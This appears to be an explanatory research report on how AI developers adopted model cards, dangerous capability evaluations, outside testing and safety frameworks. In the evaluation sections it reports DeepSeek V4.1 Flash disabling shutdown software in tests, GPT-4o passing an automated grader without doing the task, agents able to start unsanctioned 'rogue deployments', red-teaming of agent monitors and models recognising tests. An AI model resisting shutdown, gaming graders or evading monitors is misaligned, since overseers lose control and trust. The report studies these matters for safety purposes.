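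All three companies later published more. xAI published a card when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, nine months before the extensive Grok 4.6 card that Campsie and colleagues noted. Google DeepMind's two documents for Gemini 3 Pro covered the framework that its Gemini 2.5 Pro card had left out. OpenAI has published system cards, such as the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), even for updates to its image generator.

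The largest American companies now seem to publish cards regularly. The Free Systems collection has cards for five models dated September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. But the collection doesn't identify models that lack a card; GPT-4.1, for example, is absent. It also dates models only by month, so it can't show short delays.

### Cards in the wider population

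Most AI models come from small teams and individuals. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 collections of model files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as of October 2022. It found that 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had a model card. (The text once gives 44.2%, which does not match the counts.) The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

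Liang and colleagues counted any README file, the standard introductory text file, as a model card. They then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded models' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

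Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out where it fails. The share of cards with a training section was still rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling. The share with an environmental impact section was also rising, largely because two model-building programs inserted text for it automatically. About 85% of the 639 cards with that section had text that matched what the programs insert. A practice can evidently spread through a software default, without each developer deciding to adopt it.

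Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation attracts users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To account for changes affecting the whole site, they subtracted the change in downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed. They found a moderate increase.

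Each card took about 40 minutes to write, which seems to have been worthwhile for developers who wanted users. The result may not apply to companies like OpenAI, whose customers already know the products and whose reports can contain unflattering findings. But it suggests that the effort of writing a card does not by itself explain why so many models had none.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on the same site, a much smaller sample than the earlier study's. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to understand the model's inner workings. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so their figures don't show that evaluation sections spread from 15% of cards to over 90% in three years.

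### 857 Chinese releases

The definition of a model card matters especially for Chinese developers, because many of them share their models on Hugging Face with a README. Under Liang and colleagues' rule, a company like Alibaba or DeepSeek adopts model cards as soon as it uploads a README, but a stricter rule gives a very different result.

China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, relays a Reuters report on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The review covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases. Only nine of these, or 1.1% of all releases, had a result at or before launch. It found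 no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the model itself.

The 3.6% figure probably understates how often these companies report on their important models, because many releases are minor variants. Alibaba released the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions, so a single family can add 14 releases to the total if each is counted separately. Even if the average family had seven members, which is a generous assumption, the 857 releases would form about 122 families, and the 31 results could cover at most 31 of them, or about 25%.

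The long period also lowers the figure. Few developers anywhere published such results in 2021, so yearly rates would be more informative than a total. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch, so developers may still publish results for some models from the summer of 2026.

A model without published test results may still have been tested. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them medium-risk. But it has anonymised most of the results it has reported, so readers cannot match those results to particular models.

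The count also doesn't show by itself that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because it includes no American companies. A comparable American count would have to include the many small variants of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models as well as the flagships. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly score far above 3.6%, since they release fewer variants and usually publish a system card with a major model. The difference may be smaller for other American companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at xAI and Meta as well as at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing overall grades only to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral.

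At least one later Chinese release came with more information. When MiniMax unveiled its M4 model, it said that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no previously reported public breaks and had chained software flaws together to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version. SemiAnalysis found disclosures like these, tied to a named model and made at launch, for only nine of 857 releases. Whether they amount to a proper card depends on how much MiniMax published about its tests.

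### Why page counts mislead

Mitchell and colleagues imagined a card of one or two pages. The average card in Liang and colleagues' Hugging Face sample had 191 words. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 has 124 pages, and Free Systems counts about 28,000 words in the one for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 150 times the Hugging Face average.

The length of a model card is an unreliable measure of how much a developer discloses, because companies divide their material differently. Gemini 3 Pro's model card is short because most of the argument for releasing the model is in the separate framework report, while Meta put scorecards, appendices and a log of changes into one document for Muse Spark. Measuring only the model card would make Google DeepMind look much less forthcoming than it was. The card for an updated model may also be shorter without the developer having become more secretive. OpenAI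 explains in the ChatGPT Images 2.0 card that the safeguards build on those of the previous version, so it had less to describe.

Long documents can also be harder to use. Samadi argues that length can create "its own opacity" and proposes instead to judge a document by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured capability to a risk threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Anthropic and Meta have both explained decisions in ways that readers can follow, even if they disagree. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic explains that it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Meta reported that Muse Spark probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that it judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be acceptable.

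A short caveat in a system card can matter more than dozens of pages of scores. In its system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability. It also warned that the released model could behave differently from the nearly finished one it had tested. Without these caveats, a reader could easily mistake the scores for the most the model could do. By contrast, GPT-4o's scorecard condensed its results into an overall rating of "medium", which is easy to remember without the tests behind it.

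Samadi's comparison is one person's reading of eight documents, with no numerical scores and no second coder, so it cannot support a ranking. But researchers could turn its criteria into items that two people code independently, such as whether the developer reports results from before it added safeguards or names the threshold that would have stopped the release. They could then date when each developer first met each item, so a six-page card could count as early adoption of one item and a 200-page card as late adoption of another.

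## Dangerous capability evaluations

Developers usually publish the results of dangerous capability evaluations in model cards and system cards, but they can mention testing there without showing that it was serious. In its July 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta wrote that it had checked whether the model could help people make weapons and had found little, but it described no task and gave no score. Whether Meta counts as an early adopter depends on whether adoption requires publishing those details.

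### Five steps that make a test count

The developer must first name a threat, such as an amateur using the model to break into a company's network, because a hacking score by itself measures only skill. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk from Claude Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute did not count Z.ai's score as risk assessment, because Z.ai had not connected it to any risk.

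Next the developer builds a task that stands in for the threat, and a way to grade it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows how automated grading can go wrong. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials on tasks related to copying itself and gathering resources. It passed the automated grader in a few runs, but people who read the transcripts found that it had not done the task. In one of these runs, it set up a web server without the language model the server was supposed to run.

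The third step is to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company recalls that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. A determined attacker would do more, so developers now test versions trained without refusals, give them software tools and allow repeated attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

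1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12, the number of attempts OpenAI used for GPT-5.5's hacking challenges. A developer that reports only single-attempt results can therefore make the same model look much safer.

The developer also needs something to compare the model's score with, such as the scores of human experts, an earlier model or people with only an internet search. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols and gave them to 12 biologists with PhDs. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Without that figure, few readers could tell whether a model's score of 40% was alarming.

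Finally, the developer publishes the result by the day of release, while it can still affect who uses the model and how. OpenAI missed this deadline with GPT-4o, publishing the system card 87 days after release.

Adoption dates depend on whether we count any mention of testing for severe harm (the loose rule) or require all five steps (the strict rule). Meta adopted biological testing with Llama 2 in July 2023 under the loose rule, but probably not until July 2024 under the strict one, when its Llama 3 paper compared people who planned attacks with and without the model. The strict rule also moves OpenAI's date from March 2023 to September 2024, when it released o1-preview with a system card. That could put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, because Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reported assessments of catastrophic risk at the model's launch in March 2024.

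An even stricter rule might leave no adopters. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports available, those on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report included useful details that the other two left out, so a rule requiring all of these details would exclude all three.

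The rule also has to allow for developers reusing results. Part of Anthropic's case for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is that it is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and that Opus 5.5 does not reach Anthropic's higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. This reasoning is sound if Opus 5.5 is also more capable at the dangerous tasks. It makes sense to code this as an inherited result, separately from a new test.

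### First results by domain

The record begins with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which covered three kinds of danger. Outside experts compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research. Security specialists found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. METR's predecessor at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

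These results were produced under loose rules. OpenAI published no scores for the weapons questions. ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the task, and did not have access to the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some relevant ways. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both fine-tuning and the final version to make a reliable judgement.

The table gives what appear to be each developer's earliest published results for one of its own released models, including results that meet only the loose rule. It leaves out passing mentions like the one for Llama 2.

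| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | March 2023 | March 2024 | Early 2024 | By July 2024 | August 2025 |
| Cyber | March 2023 | March 2024 | Early 2024 | By July 2024 | August 2025 |
| Autonomy | March 2023 | March 2024 | Early 2024 | By June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
| Automated AI research | August 2024 | By May 2025 | Mid-2025 | By June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
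| Misalignment | September 2024 | By May 2025 | Mid-2025 | By June 2026 | August 2025 |

It is unclear when Google first reported dangerous capability evaluations. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the original models, came out in December 2023, but the table of dangerous capabilities is in a revised version. That version discusses Gemini Advanced, a name Google introduced in February 2024, and mentions a forthcoming paper with more detail, probably the one Google DeepMind published that March. Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March, so these documents don't show whether Google or Anthropic was second.

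Autonomy here mostly means autonomous replication and adaptation, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and coping with new obstacles. Anthropic's date would be a year earlier if results from outsiders counted, because METR's *Research* page dates a note on ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude to 17 March 2023, three days after the two models' release.

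Automated AI research is harder to separate from autonomy. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on machine-learning research in 2024. Anthropic reported two suites of AI research tasks for Claude 4 in May 2025, but it treats AI research as a kind of autonomy, and its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* already had a section on autonomy that February. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was below the human baseline, but that on two tasks its best attempt beat the best solution written by a human expert.

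Whether Google or OpenAI was first to publish a misalignment test depends on the definition. In early 2024, Google reported that its models generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the systems they ran on. The table covers only tests of whether a model would deceive or work against the people overseeing it. By that definition OpenAI was first, publishing a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research alongside o1-preview.

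On biological and cyber tests, Google and Anthropic followed OpenAI by about a year, Meta by up to 16 months and xAI by 29 months, or 21 months if counted from xAI's first model. On the two newer domains, Google and Anthropic followed by eight to eleven months. By 2025 both companies had safety frameworks that required tests of this kind, so the shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean they were watching OpenAI more closely.

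By June 2026 a clear gap had opened between the companies that test and the rest. The institute's expert panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The evidence behind the grades covers one flagship model from each company, so it is closer to a record of current practice than of first adoption:

| Practice, for the company's flagship model | Companies out of nine |
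|---|---|
| Biological and chemical tests | 5 |
| Cyber tests | 5 |
| Misalignment tests | 5 |
| Tests of automated AI research | 4 |
| Named outside testers before release | 4 |
| A new human uplift trial | 0 |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | 0 |

xAI accounts for the difference between five and four on internal tests. It reported nothing on AI research for Grok 4.1, though it published a much longer card for Grok 4.6 after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

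Even the leaders' results are becoming harder to classify. Anthropic reported that its latest models solved nearly all of its standard hacking challenges, so high scores no longer distinguish one model from the next. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 could not automate AI research based on the pace of recent progress and a senior official's judgement of how employees used the model. Anthropic also ran scored research tasks, but used the results only as background. The evidence it relied on may well be better than the scores, but outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

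### Human uplift trials

Human uplift trials compare how well people do on a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without a model's help. They come closer to the real threat than a quiz does because they measure what a person can do with the model's answers, but they require participants, supervisors and weeks of work.

RAND, an American research organisation, seems to have published an evaluation before any AI developer did. On 25 January 2024 it reported that teams planning a biological attack did no better with language models than with the internet alone, but it did not name the models. Six days later OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to the model scored 0.88 higher and students 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

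Meta followed in July 2024, reporting trials for both cyberattacks and weapons in its Llama 3 paper. Anthropic had done the same by February 2025, with Claude 3.7. It ran more trials for Claude 4, and according to the *System card* (2025), the results were part of the evidence behind its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

Google took a cheaper approach, using preliminary results from a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories in its late 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. In the trial, novices did physical laboratory work with the help of models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost.

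Uplift trials took about 22 months to spread from OpenAI to the other three companies, while ordinary biological tests took about 16 months to reach the same three. This is weak evidence that the higher cost of uplift trials slowed their adoption, because there are so few companies and the dates are rough.

Cost seems to matter more for whether companies keep running uplift trials than for whether they start. None of the nine flagship models in the institute's 2026 evidence had a new uplift trial. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 system card. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level biologists worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but it ran none for Opus 4.7. A record of first adoptions would count all four companies as adopters without showing that they had stopped, at least for these models.

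A more favourable explanation is that once a company assumes its models can help with biological weapons and applies the matching safeguards, it gains little from another trial of whether they can. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology. But both companies also have a higher danger level, which they concluded their models had not reached, and a trial could have tested that conclusion. A trial lasting months is also awkward for companies that release models every few weeks. If timing is the main obstacle, shared trials like Panoplia's could help, since one trial can inform decisions about several models.

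### Testing by outside bodies

Outside testing began at the same time as dangerous capability evaluations, with ARC's work on GPT-4 and Claude. Google soon followed, giving unnamed outside groups several weeks of access to a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra. Meta appears not to have named outside testers for severe risks until Muse Spark in 2026, about two years after it published its own tests. The testers included Apollo Research, the security company Irregular and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

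Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. The greater risk for developers is losing control over a secret model and over what outsiders write about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its members' practices, says that outside tests can confirm a company's claims and add expertise the company lacks. However, the report recommends such tests only "where appropriate".

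Companies have gradually given testers better access. Google's 2023 testers worked mostly with the safety filters on, though some could turn a few of them down. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that testers of o3 received both early versions and the final candidates. For GPT-5, it offered a version without refusals or filters. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that testers still needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything they had learned before release.

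Outside testing can also finish late. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI employees had begun using it. The institute writes that no other company disclosed whether outside testing ended before or after internal use began, but its evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark ended before employees used the model widely.

METR tried to close this gap with a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's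 knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact confidential information, and they could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

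Four companies finished the pilot, but participants had the right to leave silently, so a dated record could omit a company that started and then left. No company led the others in the pilot, because METR organised it for all four at once. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

METR's work on internal monitoring shows how a practice can pass from one company to another through an adviser. An Anthropic employee proposed that someone from METR spend three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR published the results on 26 March 2026 and said it hoped to do the same elsewhere. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published 210 days later, on 22 October. Anthropic's example probably helped, since METR could show OpenAI how the exercise worked. But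 OpenAI's agents had also caused public incidents that year, which would have given the company a reason to test its monitoring anyway.

Independent review, in which outsiders check a company's own evaluations, has a similar history. METR published a review of OpenAI's methods for its open-weight gpt-oss models on 23 October 2025 and a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk five days later. The institute found no such review for any of the nine flagship models it assessed, but two of the companies had already tried the practice. Anthropic has continued it, and METR published its latest review of an Anthropic risk report on 5 November 2026.

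*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide. It places the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that do outside assessments, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but METR's account of its own pilot supports the low rating of current practice.

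### How companies respond to the findings

If outside tests led companies to fix problems, rivals would have a good reason to copy the practice. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for such fixes. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

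They then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could be a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and credited it to the finding.

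The researchers found visible company action on only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The study measures only what the public can verify, as the researchers note, so the 86% does not show that companies ignored 154 problems. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the tester. Some pre-release findings may also lead to changes that confidentiality agreements keep secret.

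The public record matters a great deal to the spread of evaluations, because a company deciding whether to invite outside testers can learn from a rival's experience only if it can see what the rival gained. It would rarely find an example, so companies that invite testers may instead be imitating leading developers. Testing is also easier to adopt when developers rarely respond to outside findings, because a company can accept the findings without committing to act on them.

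### Outsiders first in China

Outsiders have initiated most dangerous capability testing of Chinese models. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which it produced in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. It produced the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement. The first of those three, on DeepSeek-V3, came out on 12 February 2025, about seven weeks after the model's release.

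Chinese institutions followed in July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory also released a technical report on its tests of Chinese and Western models for dangers including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, scheming and self-replication. It reported that no model crossed its red lines, though some reached a lower warning level. CAICT, the government-linked institute, published its largely anonymised evaluations the same month. In November Concordia AI launched a platform for tracking the risks of leading models over time.

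The developers themselves had published very little. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no dangerous capability evaluations by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba for their flagship models, and Z.ai confirmed in the institute's survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. MiniMax's later disclosures about M4's hacking and code-breaking abilities are closer to a developer's own evaluation. They would meet the loose rule, but the strict rule would also require the methods and comparisons.

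Outsiders could test first partly because they did not need permission. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models, so a tester can even train away a model's refusals, which ARC could not do with GPT-4. According to the institute, China also had no binding national rule requiring developers to assess these dangers, although official guidance recommended regular testing.

In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often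 seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

Fangcun found that the new model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems on several safety tests. DeepSeek may have learned from outside criticism, though it has not said so, or it may simply have improved its training. Fangcun's tests should not count as adoption by DeepSeek. The record needs one column for whether anyone has tested a model and another for whether its developer has, since outside tests that begin after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it.

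Western developers also relied on outsiders for several of their first results. ARC ran the autonomy tests of GPT-4 and Claude, Apollo Research ran the scheming tests of o1-preview, and RAND published an uplift trial before OpenAI did. The main difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers access before release and then built their own evaluation teams. If Chinese developers do the same, their first evaluations may well reuse tests that Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Fangcun have already run on their models.

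## Responsible scaling policies and other safety frameworks

A safety framework is supposed to state what a developer will do if it learns that a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Such a finding is of little use to a developer that hasn't decided how to respond. Frameworks are easier to date than tests because each company publishes its framework as a separate document and METR keeps a list.

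### Twelve companies in 17 months

The table shows when each developer first published a framework and how long this was after 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Where only the month or year is certain, the lag is a range.

| Developer | First framework | Days behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 90 |
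| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 241 |
| Magic | July 2024 | 286–316 |
| Naver | 2024, after Google DeepMind | 242–469 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 503 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 508 |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | 510 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia | February 2025 | 501–528 |
| DeepSeek | 3 December 2026 | 1,171 |

Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves a copy of METR's list from March 2026. The list gives the exact day for Meta and Microsoft, but only the month for the first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If we know only that OpenAI published in December 2023, its lag could be anywhere from 73 to 103 days, so for the early followers the exact date on the company's own document is worth finding. For the companies that published in February 2025, being off by a few days hardly matters.

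The order within that month is also uncertain. In a summary dated 8 February 2025, METR lists Amazon and G42 among the companies with policies, but not Cohere or Nvidia. Their absence doesn't prove that they published later, since METR also left out Magic and Naver, which had published in 2024.

Four companies followed Anthropic in the first 16 months, and then seven did so in a single month.

### The promise at Seoul

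The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The chipmaker Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

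The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them, for example by securing the weights of unreleased models. It would also decide beforehand what to do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

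The companies also agreed to accountability measures. They would give named people responsibility for the commitments and enough resources to carry them out. They would report their progress publicly, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They would also explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders played in the process.

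All of this was voluntary, and the only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully met the promise. Those ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something by then. METR, which uses a less strict standard, lists frameworks from ten of the sixteen. The share of companies that kept the promise is therefore 38% if a framework must be complete, or 63% if an incomplete one counts.

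A framework's publication date is also a poor guide to when the company began to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers, and OpenAI's as still in progress. xAI's final version was only a few months old at the time, while OpenAI had published its first framework almost two years earlier. Either xAI implemented its framework very quickly or the two companies define implementation differently.

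### A median that falls in the deadline month

If Anthropic is the leader and all 19 other signatories are followers, the median lag is about 17 months. By METR's count in December 2025, eleven of the 19 had adopted a framework. The median for the 19 is the tenth adoption, which was the sixth of the seven in February 2025.

The monthly hazard, the chance that a company without a framework adopts one in a given month, suggests that this lag reflects a deadline in February 2025 rather than the time a typical developer takes to imitate a leader. From October 2023 to January 2025, four companies adopted frameworks over roughly 270 company-months, counting each company only until it adopted, which is a hazard of about 1.5% a month. In February 2025, seven of the remaining 15 adopted, or 47%. Gradual learning from rivals would not make companies thirty times as likely to adopt in the month of a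 deadline and then stop adopting afterward.

None of the remaining eight signatories adopted a framework between March and November 2025. That is only 72 company-months, so even at the old rate of 1.5% per company per month, there was about a one in three chance of seeing no adoptions. This is too little data to tell whether the deadline had already prompted every willing company to adopt or the pace had simply returned to its earlier level.

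For the seven February adopters, the lag is essentially the 510 days between Anthropic's publication and the Paris summit. If Anthropic had published six months earlier, all seven lags would be six months longer, even if the followers had behaved the same way. Counting from the Seoul promise is more informative. Meta and xAI used nearly all the time they had. Meta published 258 days after making the promise, a week before the deadline, and xAI posted its draft on the last day.

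An event history model could include the deadline as a variable that equals 1 for signatories in February 2025 and 0 otherwise. But that variable would account for seven of the eleven adoptions, leaving four to estimate the influence of peers. Mallinson and Jansa found that estimates for state policies were unstable with fewer than about 20 adoptions. Even the remaining four include OpenAI, which had a request from the British government, and Google DeepMind, which published four days before the Seoul commitments.

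### How the choice of followers changes the lag

Using the signatories as the at-risk set makes adoption look faster than it was, because early adopters were especially likely to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Magic published its framework in July 2024, more than six months before the UK government added names to its list in February 2025. The promise was easy for these companies to make because they had already done the hardest part. Treating them as signatories from September 2023 onwards means selecting companies for the set based on signatures they gave later.

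A cleaner approach is to measure from 21 May 2024 and include only the 13 original signatories that had no framework yet. Seven of them had published one by the end of February 2025, and the median lag from the promise was about nine months. This is a reasonable estimate of how well companies keep a promise of this kind, but it can't be extended to companies that never made one.

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so a study of signatories would miss the newest adopter. Adding DeepSeek and the other four non-signatories in Wan and colleagues' transparency index brings the number of followers to 24. Eleven of them had adopted a safety framework by December 2025, and DeepSeek became the twelfth a year later, so half have now done so. Including the five non-signatories raises the median lag from 17 months to more than 38. If another company in the group also published a framework in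 2026, the median would be lower, but still over 26 months, because METR had counted only eleven adopters in the group by December 2025.

The shorter median is also sensitive to how a framework is defined. According to METR, the policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia contain no capability thresholds. A rule that requires a framework to state which capabilities trigger safeguards would probably exclude all three. That would leave eight adopters among the 19 followers, and there would be no median because fewer than half would have adopted. Counting IBM and Samsung as adopters would make little difference, because both published their documents around the same deadline.

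### Which parts of a framework spread

Two companies' frameworks can have very little in common. METR compared all twelve policies on nine elements. The table shows METR's results separately for the five companies that published in 2023 and 2024 and the seven that published in February 2025.

| Element | All 12 | First five | February seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | 5 | 7 |
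| Accountability | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Every element of these frameworks has spread beyond the early adopters. The least common is full capability elicitation, which Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia all lack. Without it, tests may be too weak to show that a model has reached a threshold, and the threshold then offers no protection.

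The elements found in every company's policy are also the easiest to satisfy. METR counts accountability as present if a company says it intends to set up internal and external oversight. A company meets the condition on updates by saying it will revise its policy periodically and describing how. Promising to stop training a valuable model is a much bigger commitment. Only six companies have conditions for halting both development and deployment, and Cohere has them for neither.

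The wording of the Seoul commitments may explain part of the pattern. The commitments mention security for unreleased weights, and so do the frameworks of all seven February adopters. Only four of the seven frameworks mention elicitation, which the commitments leave out. We would expect this if the companies drafted their frameworks from the text they had signed, though seven companies are too few to rule out chance.

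Companies also differ in the dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover hacking or malware. Automated AI research is the clearest example of a danger covered mostly by early adopters. Four of the first five policies include it (all but Naver's), but only Microsoft's and Amazon's do among the seven from February. A company far from automating research may see no reason to write rules for it, though this explains G42's omission better than Meta's.

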